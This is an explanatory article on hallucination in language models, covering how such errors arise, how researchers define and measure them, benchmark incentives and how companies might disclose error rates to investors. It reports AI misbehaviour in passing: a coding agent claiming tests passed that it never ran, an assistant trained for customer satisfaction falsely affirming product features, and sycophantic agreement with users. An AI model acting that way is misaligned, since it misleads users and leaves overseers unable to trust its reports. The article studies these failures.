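# Confidently false output in language models: how it is measured and how companies should disclose what remains

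## Background: how models answer, how they are tested and what companies file

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It can state something false in the same assured tone it uses for something true. Researchers usually call this a hallucination, though "confidently false output" is more literal. Developers have made these errors rarer but have not found a way to remove them all, so a company that sells a model, or runs part of its business on one, is working with a product that has an error rate.

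In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. When OpenAI asked for Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three wrong dates.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, also reports three wrong titles, but they came from three chatbots rather than one, so the two accounts may describe separate trials. ChatGPT gave the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek named a thesis on algebraic methods, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama named one on learning and playing games, at MIT in 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001. None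 of the three chatbots searched the web.

Each of these answers looks like a correct one, with a believable topic and a specific year. Someone who did not already know the title could not have spotted the error from the wording.

### How a model produces an answer

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict how each one continues. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

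The unit of prediction is the token, a chunk of text that may be a word or a part of one. (One model splits the name DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K.) At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so that the penalty shrinks. Over a whole body of training text the quantity to minimise is the average of

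−log p(x),

where x is a piece of text and p(x) is the probability that the model gives it.

This formula does not measure whether the text is true. As OpenAI points out, the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate. An obituary with the wrong birth date changes the weights in the same way as one with the right date.

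Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward can be based on people's ratings or comparisons of answers, or on a computer's check of the answer, which works well for sums and code. Developers often use post-training partly to reduce false answers, and it does remove many of them. Others remain, partly because the usual ways of scoring models favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

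When a user types a question, the finished model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply w₁, w₂, …, wₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

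The software commonly picks each token partly at random, favoring more likely ones, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Kalai and colleagues asked one DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when the birthday is in autumn.

No step in this procedure checks the words against the facts. A high probability means that the words fit the patterns of the training text and the rewards of post-training. Words that fit are very likely to be correct when they state a fact that thousands of documents repeat, but they may be wrong about something few documents mention, such as the title of one dissertation.

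Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, which helps with problems that a model can work through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without the extra steps answered "a sugar cube" and defended each line of that answer, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before it arrived at a coffee bean. But the model generates its chain of thought token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the extra steps can expose an error in logic but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, such as the title of a dissertation.

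The field distinguishes a model from a system, which can supply the model with outside information. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content filters and web access. If the system runs a search, it adds the text of the pages it finds to the input, and the model generates its answer from that longer input. The error rate of a bare model can therefore differ considerably from that of the product customers use. Both rates can also change over time because developers keep updating their systems after release.

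### Benchmarks, graders and system cards

Developers and outside researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. Because the questions and the rule are the same for every model, they can use the scores to compare different models or two versions of one model.

A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, applies the rule. For a question with a single right answer, the grader marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer or said that it did not know. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions but takes judgment for free text. Suppose a model is asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The grader has the true title as a reference, but must still decide whether a reply with one word missing is right, and whether "I'm not certain, but it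 may have been…" followed by a wrong title is an error or an abstention. Two careful graders could differ on both, which would change the reported error rate.

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular benchmarks score answers. Several use multiple-choice questions, and one, SWE-bench, asks for software repairs and tests the repaired code. Four use a language model as grader, and they warn that such a grader may occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Nine of the ten mark replies only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a false answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which an abstention can earn some credit. The headline figure for the other nine is accuracy, the share of right answers, so a reader who has only that figure can't tell how many of the remaining replies were errors and how many were abstentions.

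Readers can find more detail in the system card, where a developer reports its tests of a new model on release. Some developers use the older term "model card". OpenAI, for example, uses results from the GPT-5 system card to report the shares of right answers, errors and abstentions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But OpenAI says that measures of accuracy alone dominate both public leaderboards and model cards.

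System cards have a technical readership of researchers, journalists who cover the field, and businesses deciding which model to build on. The developer writes the card and largely decides which tests to include and how to describe them. Some developers disclose a good deal, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, overall, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and evaluate the most advanced models. A system card is not a securities filing, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares and other securities, has no form that prescribes its contents.

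### What companies file for investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it generally has to file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes its two parts. Part I is the prospectus, which the company must deliver to everyone who is offered the shares or buys them. Part II contains exhibits and further information that the company files with the SEC but does not have to send to investors.

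The two most relevant sections of the prospectus are "Risk factors", which describes what could harm the business or the investment, and "Management's discussion and analysis", in which managers explain the company's financial results and what might change them. A company could also describe its models' reliability in the section on the business itself, which covers its products.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a current example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed it on 26 October 2026. The risk factors start on page 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rival company SpaceX. These page counts don't show whether the risk factors include any error rates.

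The SEC's staff reads registration statements and sends comments, and companies often revise the prospectus in response. The staff checks disclosure, not whether the shares are a good investment, and the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on initial public offerings says that a review does not guarantee a complete or accurate filing. The company and the others who prepared the filing are responsible for it. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, lets buyers of the shares sue over an important falsehood or omission. The people they can sue include everyone who signed the statement, the directors, and the underwriters, which are the investment banks that manage and sell the offering. Buyers can also sue accountants, engineers and other experts over any part that those experts agreed to be named as having prepared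 or certified. An outside laboratory that let a company name it as the certifier of an error rate would plausibly count as such an expert. Everyone except the company has a defence, which broadly requires proof that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

Once its shares are trading, a US company files reports on a schedule, and the main one is the annual report on Form 10-K. Item 1A covers risk factors, and Item 7 contains management's discussion. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* says that Item 1A in practice focuses on the risks themselves, not on how the company addresses them. Item 7 may describe what management is doing about a risk, along with any known trends or uncertainties that could substantially affect results. An investor who wants to know both how often a company's model is wrong and what the company does about it may therefore have to combine information from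 the two sections.

Companies file a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the financial year. It is a shorter version of the annual report and also has places for risk factors and management's discussion. The SEC (2026) has proposed letting companies file a half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of the quarterly ones. This was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits of the change and understated the harms. For a company whose models change every few months, a half-yearly report could skip a whole model generation.

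Anyone can read the 10-K and the 10-Q on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The main readers are shareholders and professional analysts. The SEC's staff reviews some of the reports, but the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify that each report is accurate. The law forbids a company to make seriously false or misleading statements in the reports, or to leave out important facts if the omission would mislead a reader.

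A company must file a current report, Form 8-K, when certain events happen, in most cases within four business days, rather than wait for its next scheduled report. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists corporate and financial events, including a bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the end of a major contract. The form has no standing section for risk factors or management's discussion. If a large customer cancelled its contract because a model kept inventing facts, the cancellation could trigger an 8-K, but the invented facts alone would not. Under Item 8.01, a company can also report anything else it considers important, which could include a change in a model's error rate. Investors and analysts watch these reports closely because they arrive so soon after the event, and the company is responsible for what it says in them.

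None of the four forms has a line for a model's error rate. A company may still have to disclose the rate, depending largely on whether it is material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Developers that publish their models' error rates tend to put them in system cards, which most shareholders have no particular reason to read. If some false output always remains, how should it be measured, and whom should the company tell?

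## What counts as confidently false output

Anyone who wants to count errors needs a rule for deciding which replies to count, and published rules differ. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible but false statements. The US standards agency NIST prefers the word "confabulation" and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) summarises it, means false content that a system presents confidently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a strict rule under which only confident errors count. A definition with three conditions captures most of what these have in common:

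- the model asserts something as fact;
- what it asserts is false;
- the confidence it shows is higher than its reliability warrants.

### What each condition excludes

Output counts as confidently false only if it asserts something, which excludes fiction. It isn't obvious that a program can assert anything, because assertion normally involves an intention to convey something. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, avoids this problem by arguing that a model's output works like an assertion when it responds to a request for facts. Sentences about a prime minister falling into a pond are not assertions if the user asked for a comic story, but they are if the user asked when it happened. A grader therefore has to see the prompt as well as the reply.

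Correct guesses don't count as confidently false output. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and answers "10 September", it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A right answer is not counted, even though the model had no more basis for it than for the 364 wrong ones. A count of false statements therefore understates how often a model makes claims it has no basis for.

Confidently false output excludes errors that the model openly hedges. The annotation rules of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, count a fabricated claim presented as fact as a hallucination and a wrong answer given with hesitation as an ordinary error. Two annotators applied these rules to replies from 17 models. Their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people who have the right answers can make this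 distinction consistently.

Deciding how much hedging is enough is harder. Kim and colleagues treat a reply as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. This rule is easy to apply, but it lets any hedge excuse any error. Suppose a model begins every reply with "I may be wrong, but", and is wrong 2% of the time about geography and 60% of the time about case law. The hedge is about right for geography but far too weak for case law. The notice in many chat windows that AI may make mistakes has the same defect, because it appears with every answer and so doesn't help users identify which ones to check.

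### Calibration

Whether a hedge is strong enough depends on calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. When a calibrated model says it is "90% sure" of each of 100 answers, about 90 are right. A model that gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, because if each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the total would usually fall within about six of 90. Luck would be harder to dismiss if the model got seven of ten right, because a model that is truly 90% reliable does that badly about 7 times in 100.

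Had the model said "70% sure" each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on these questions and would still have made 30 errors. One common measure, the Brier score, shows how much this would have improved matters. It is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Saying "90%" throughout gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Saying "70%" throughout gives 0.21. A model that said "100%" for the 70 right answers and "0%" for the 30 wrong ones would score zero. Calibration makes the overall warning honest, but the user also needs to know which answers to distrust.

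All 30 errors in the example are confidently false, because the model presented each one at 90% when answers with that label were right only 70% of the time. Unhedged statements are harder to classify. They imply near certainty, but nobody has set an exact probability. A model whose unhedged statements are right 99.9% of the time is hardly overconfident in general, yet readers get no warning of the rare false ones. The usual practice is to count every unhedged false answer, which treats an unhedged statement as a claim of certainty. That seems the right convention for a figure that outsiders will rely on.

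Calibration does not require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration takes far less computation than accuracy. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Confidence can appear in the wording of an answer ("certainly 1912", "perhaps 1912"), as a stated number, or only as a probability inside the model, and these may not match. The model generates both the wording and the number as text, so either can be wrong, just as the date can. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the confidence models express in words is often too high.

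To get an internal probability, Terven and colleagues show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the raw scores that the model gives to the tokens "True" and "False". If those scores are t and f, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(t − f)),

so a lead of 2 for "True" gives about 0.88. This is different from the probability of the reply itself, which is tiny for any long reply because so many other wordings were possible. The raw figure can be miscalibrated too, so they adjust it using a separate set of answers that they have already marked right or wrong.

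The definition depends only on the confidence expressed to the user. If a model's internal confidence in an answer is 40% but the product displays the answer without a hedge, the user cannot know that.

### False about the world, or false about a document

A statement is false relative to some source of truth, and graders don't all use the same one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives the example of a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who studies general questions might call it correct.

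Researchers call a conflict with the world a factuality error and a conflict with the supplied documents or instructions a faithfulness error. Many replies contain both. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, and the model's summary says that it exceeded them. But a reply can contain one error without the other. *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a hypothetical document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris", which is true but unfaithful to the document. "Cape Town" would have been faithful but false if the user had asked only where the Games took place.

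One definition can cover both kinds of error. When the task is to report what a document says, the answer "Paris" is a claim that the document says Paris, which is false if the document says something else. The definition must specify what answers are checked against. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what it takes as the truth, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence if two disagree. For a tool that reads contracts, the contract should presumably take precedence, however odd its terms, whereas a general assistant's answers should be checked against facts about the world.

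Researchers have used the term "extrinsic hallucination" in different ways. In older research on summaries, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source, and an "extrinsic" one adds something the source can't confirm, which may well be true. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Rates of extrinsic hallucination from two papers may therefore measure different things.

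### Lying, flattery, stale facts and bad reasoning

Output can be confidently false without the belief and intention to deceive that lying requires. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Google did not intend to mislead anyone.

Researchers can partly test whether a model's claims follow its internal estimates. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability that a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question as its "belief", and correlates this with what the model then claims. A correlation near +1 means that claims follow beliefs, even if the beliefs are mistaken. A correlation near −1 means that the model systematically claims the opposite of what it believes, which is the pattern of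 lying. A correlation near zero means that its claims have little to do with its beliefs.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3-8b as a shopping assistant that had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. The model claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases. After further training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, it did so in 84.5%. They conclude that the training mostly weakened the link between the model's claims and its beliefs, and distorted the beliefs themselves much less.

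These claims all count as confidently false if the product lacks the feature, because they mislead the customer either way. Liu and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong, and exclude cases where training has rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. But their formal test checks only whether the output contains a false claim, so it can't separate the two. Since customers and investors can't inspect a model's internal probabilities, the practical rule for a published rate is one based on output alone.

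Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users to win their approval, whether or not they are right. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model confirms it, the reply is both sycophantic and confidently false. Praise for a weak poem is also sycophantic, but it contains no factual claim for a grader to check.

Bang and colleagues do not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, in 2021. They treat such errors separately because fixing them takes newer information, whereas preventing invented facts takes a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge. Under the three conditions, however, the Tokyo answer is confidently false output, because it is false and given without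 any sign of doubt. Had the model said that Tokyo was the latest as of September 2023, the statement would have been true. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the narrower rule, since they can seldom check what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it included Wikipedia.

Some definitions are wider. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, includes logical fallacies. Faulty reasoning meets the three conditions only when it produces a false statement, either in an intermediate step or in the conclusion. In chess, which Liu and colleagues use as a test bed, "White can capture the queen in one move" is a false statement if a pawn blocks the path. A model that represents the board correctly but chooses a weak move has played badly without making a false statement.

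### Hard cases

Suppose a model makes a true claim about a drug and cites a journal article that doesn't exist. The reply contains two assertions, and the one about the article is false. Liu and colleagues break replies into single claims for this reason. A grader who marks whole replies and looks only at the main answer would mark this one correct, so the error rate would not include the invented article.

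An answer that accepts a false premise also asserts it. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major soaked but smiling. A month later the same prompt produced a reply that no such event was on record, although other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. The October reply counts as confidently false output even though the user introduced the falsehood. A leading question makes the error easier to understand, but users often ask leading questions.

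When a fact is disputed, the grader may have no true answer to compare the output against. Bang and colleagues don't count a controversial statement as a hallucination if something in the training data supports it. Liu and colleagues allow a third verdict, "unknown", which doesn't count as an error. Neither rule covers the most common error with disputed facts, which is presenting an open question as settled. For example, "Historians agree that the letter is a forgery" is false if historians don't agree, even if the letter is a forgery, and a grader can check whether they agree. Evaluators should exclude claims they can't check from the error count and report how many they excluded.

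A coding agent may report that all tests passed when it never ran them. This report is checked against the session log, so it is false even if the tests would have passed. Liu and colleagues also count an agent's claim to have clicked a nonexistent button as false. The log can't show whether the agent's statement came from a muddled record of its own actions or from training that rewarded reports of success, but the statement counts as confidently false output either way.

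The definition does not cover a summary that misleads even though every line is true. Liang and colleagues call this paltering and give the example of an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Paltering can do as much harm as a false statement. But when they asked people to identify paltering and similar rhetoric, agreement between raters was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including such cases in an error rate would make it much less reliable, so they are better measured separately.

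### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) collects the objections to using the word for language models: a model perceives nothing, so it can't misperceive, and the word can make plain errors sound like a charming quirk. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) add that the metaphor points to the wrong remedy, because it suggests that better inputs would stop a model from making things up. That argument now looks weak because, as Liu and colleagues note, giving models documents to work from substantially reduces false answers, though it doesn't eliminate them. Liu and colleagues defend the word as too well established to replace, but say it needs a clear definition.

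"Confabulation" is the clinical term for a false story that fills a gap in memory, told without any intention to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't suggest perception. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that it still borrows from human psychology, and that it implies something unusual happens when the output is false, although the same token-by-token process produces the true answers. Researchers also use the word for different sets of errors. Terven and colleagues describe a method that applies it to arbitrary errors, which tend to change when someone asks again. Kim and colleagues apply it to errors that no rewording corrects. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is confabulating only in Kim and colleagues' sense.

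Hicks, Humphries and Slater call ChatGPT's output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is up to and need not be false, whereas a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text with no concern for truth, so all its output qualifies, including the true parts. They call bullshit "soft" if it involves only indifference to truth, and "hard" if it also involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and more tentative about the hard kind.

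Fisher doubts that a mindless program can be indifferent to the truth, or even count as a speaker, and offers a definition of bullshit that doesn't require mental states. Under this definition, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. A system that checks its answers against outside sources is therefore not bullshitting, even if the sources are misleading. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also defends the term without requiring a mind behind the output. It applies the phrase "bullshit without bullshitter" to any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy. *Hallucinating with AI* reports Gunkel and Coghlan's observation that people who reject "hallucination" for treating software as human then choose another word that does the same. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) asks for concepts aimed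 at specific kinds of bad output instead of blanket moral judgements.

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment also counts against a blanket verdict, because it suggests that indifference to truth is a matter of degree and depends on how a developer trains the model. They measured how closely the assistant's claims followed the product information it had, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The figure fell from 0.575 before the training for customer satisfaction to 0.269 after it. A term that covers true statements as well as false ones also can't serve as the basis of an error rate, whatever its philosophical merits.

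### How the definition changes the count

Most researchers agree that confident errors differ from hedged ones, but few measure them separately. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

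An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the distinction matters. They took factual questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked each again in about ten wordings and under various settings. Some errors disappeared. The researchers compare these to the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

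| Result of asking again | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, never hedged | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, hedged at least once | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues count the top two rows as hallucinations. Those rows' share of the wrongly answered questions falls from 98% to 68% with the extra instruction, although the models are unchanged.

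The labels describe questions, not individual replies. A question goes into the bottom row if the model hedged under any of the conditions, even if its original answer was false and unhedged. A customer who used the original wording would have received that unhedged answer. The labels suit Kim and colleagues' purpose, which is to find out what a model can be brought to say, but a company that used them to calculate its error rate would report fewer confident errors than its customers see. To measure that rate, it has to grade the replies its product gives.

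## Why some false answers survive training

Some false answers survive training even though developers want to remove them and have many ways of trying. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of this work published in *Nature* in April, keeps both arguments and adds experiments on newer models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

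### Producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

A model that produces only true statements must in some sense be able to tell them from false ones. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality by using the language model itself to classify statements as true or false.

They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. All the training text comes from V. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are random picks from E. The model labels an item "valid" if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. The result is

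err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones.
- δ compares two totals for the texts above the threshold: the probability the model gives them and the probability they have in the source of the training text. It is the gap between the two.

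The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of mislabelling an item. The model accepts an erroneous text only if it generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Accepting it therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model also puts about 30% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for very little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% must be on errors.

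Guessing a birthday is a simple way to check the inequality. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the true one. This makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

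The argument depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training source but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the training penalty, so the penalty is not yet at its minimum. Pretraining therefore tends to push δ towards zero. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

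The inequality holds for any architecture, and it assumes error-free training text, which favors the model. But it is uninformative for true-or-false questions, where there is one error for each valid answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side cannot rise meaningfully above zero. (Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.) It also doesn't guarantee errors when δ is large. A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that recites random documents from error-free training text, but both are badly calibrated and of little use as language models.

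### Facts with no pattern

The inequality matters only where a model has trouble separating valid statements from errors. Spelling has patterns, so models learn it well. Other tasks, such as counting letters, have a pattern that some models are too limited to use. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A better model can avoid errors of this kind.

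Birthdays follow no pattern, so even a better model can't work out those missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala had already studied such "arbitrary" facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The later work extends their result to cover questions and abstentions, and bases it on the singleton rate. That rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

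If the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes this as the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. This is because if one mention is removed at random and treated as the new one, the person is missing from the remaining text only if that was their sole mention, which is true 20% of the time. A calibrated base model produces dates for people who are not in the training text at about the same rate, and almost all of those dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

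The 20 million single mentions matter because they indicate how many people the training text has left out. This does not mean that models forget facts they have seen once, and the model may have memorised all 20 million mentions. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so a product whose users mostly ask about celebrities would do better.

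The full bound has correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the error rate must be at least about 18% with 100 million examples and at least about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large N.

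This explanation only partly fits real models. They rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and those appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. The explanation fits invented references less well. Authors, publishers and other scholars all repeat the title of a book or article, so the singleton rate for titles should be low, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate explains only some invented facts.

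*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on Kalai and Vempala's earlier result, separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that it does so at roughly the rate of unseen facts. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the amount of training text, so the bound guarantees nothing for a large enough collection. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence by making an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. A company therefore can't derive its product's error rate from the theory and has to measure it.

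### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, the expected score of the guess is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

while "I don't know" scores 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses gains about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, and a model that abstains gets nothing. The same holds for any chance above zero, so abstaining is never the best policy on such a test. If each wrong answer cost a point, the guess would be worth −0.8 and the model would do better to abstain.

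Even a graded scale can favour guessing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks, of which only WildBench can give an abstention some credit. WildBench's grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. However, "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions in a well-known test of social bias.

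For the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four models in February 2026, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores the researchers published.

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
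|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer that wanted the highest accuracy score would leave the safeguard out.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, which is likely, but they don't measure it. One of their comparisons suggests that the pressure is not overwhelming. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini even though it got only 16.0% right. It abstained on most questions and got 20.8% wrong.

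Post-training can also encourage falsehood even when no benchmark is involved. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, trained for customer satisfaction, is a similar case. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention would not fix either problem.

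### What exactly is inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, though readers often take all this as proof that the problem is permanent. *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a guide from IIT's university library, cites Kalai and colleagues but calls hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. They add that no system can reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

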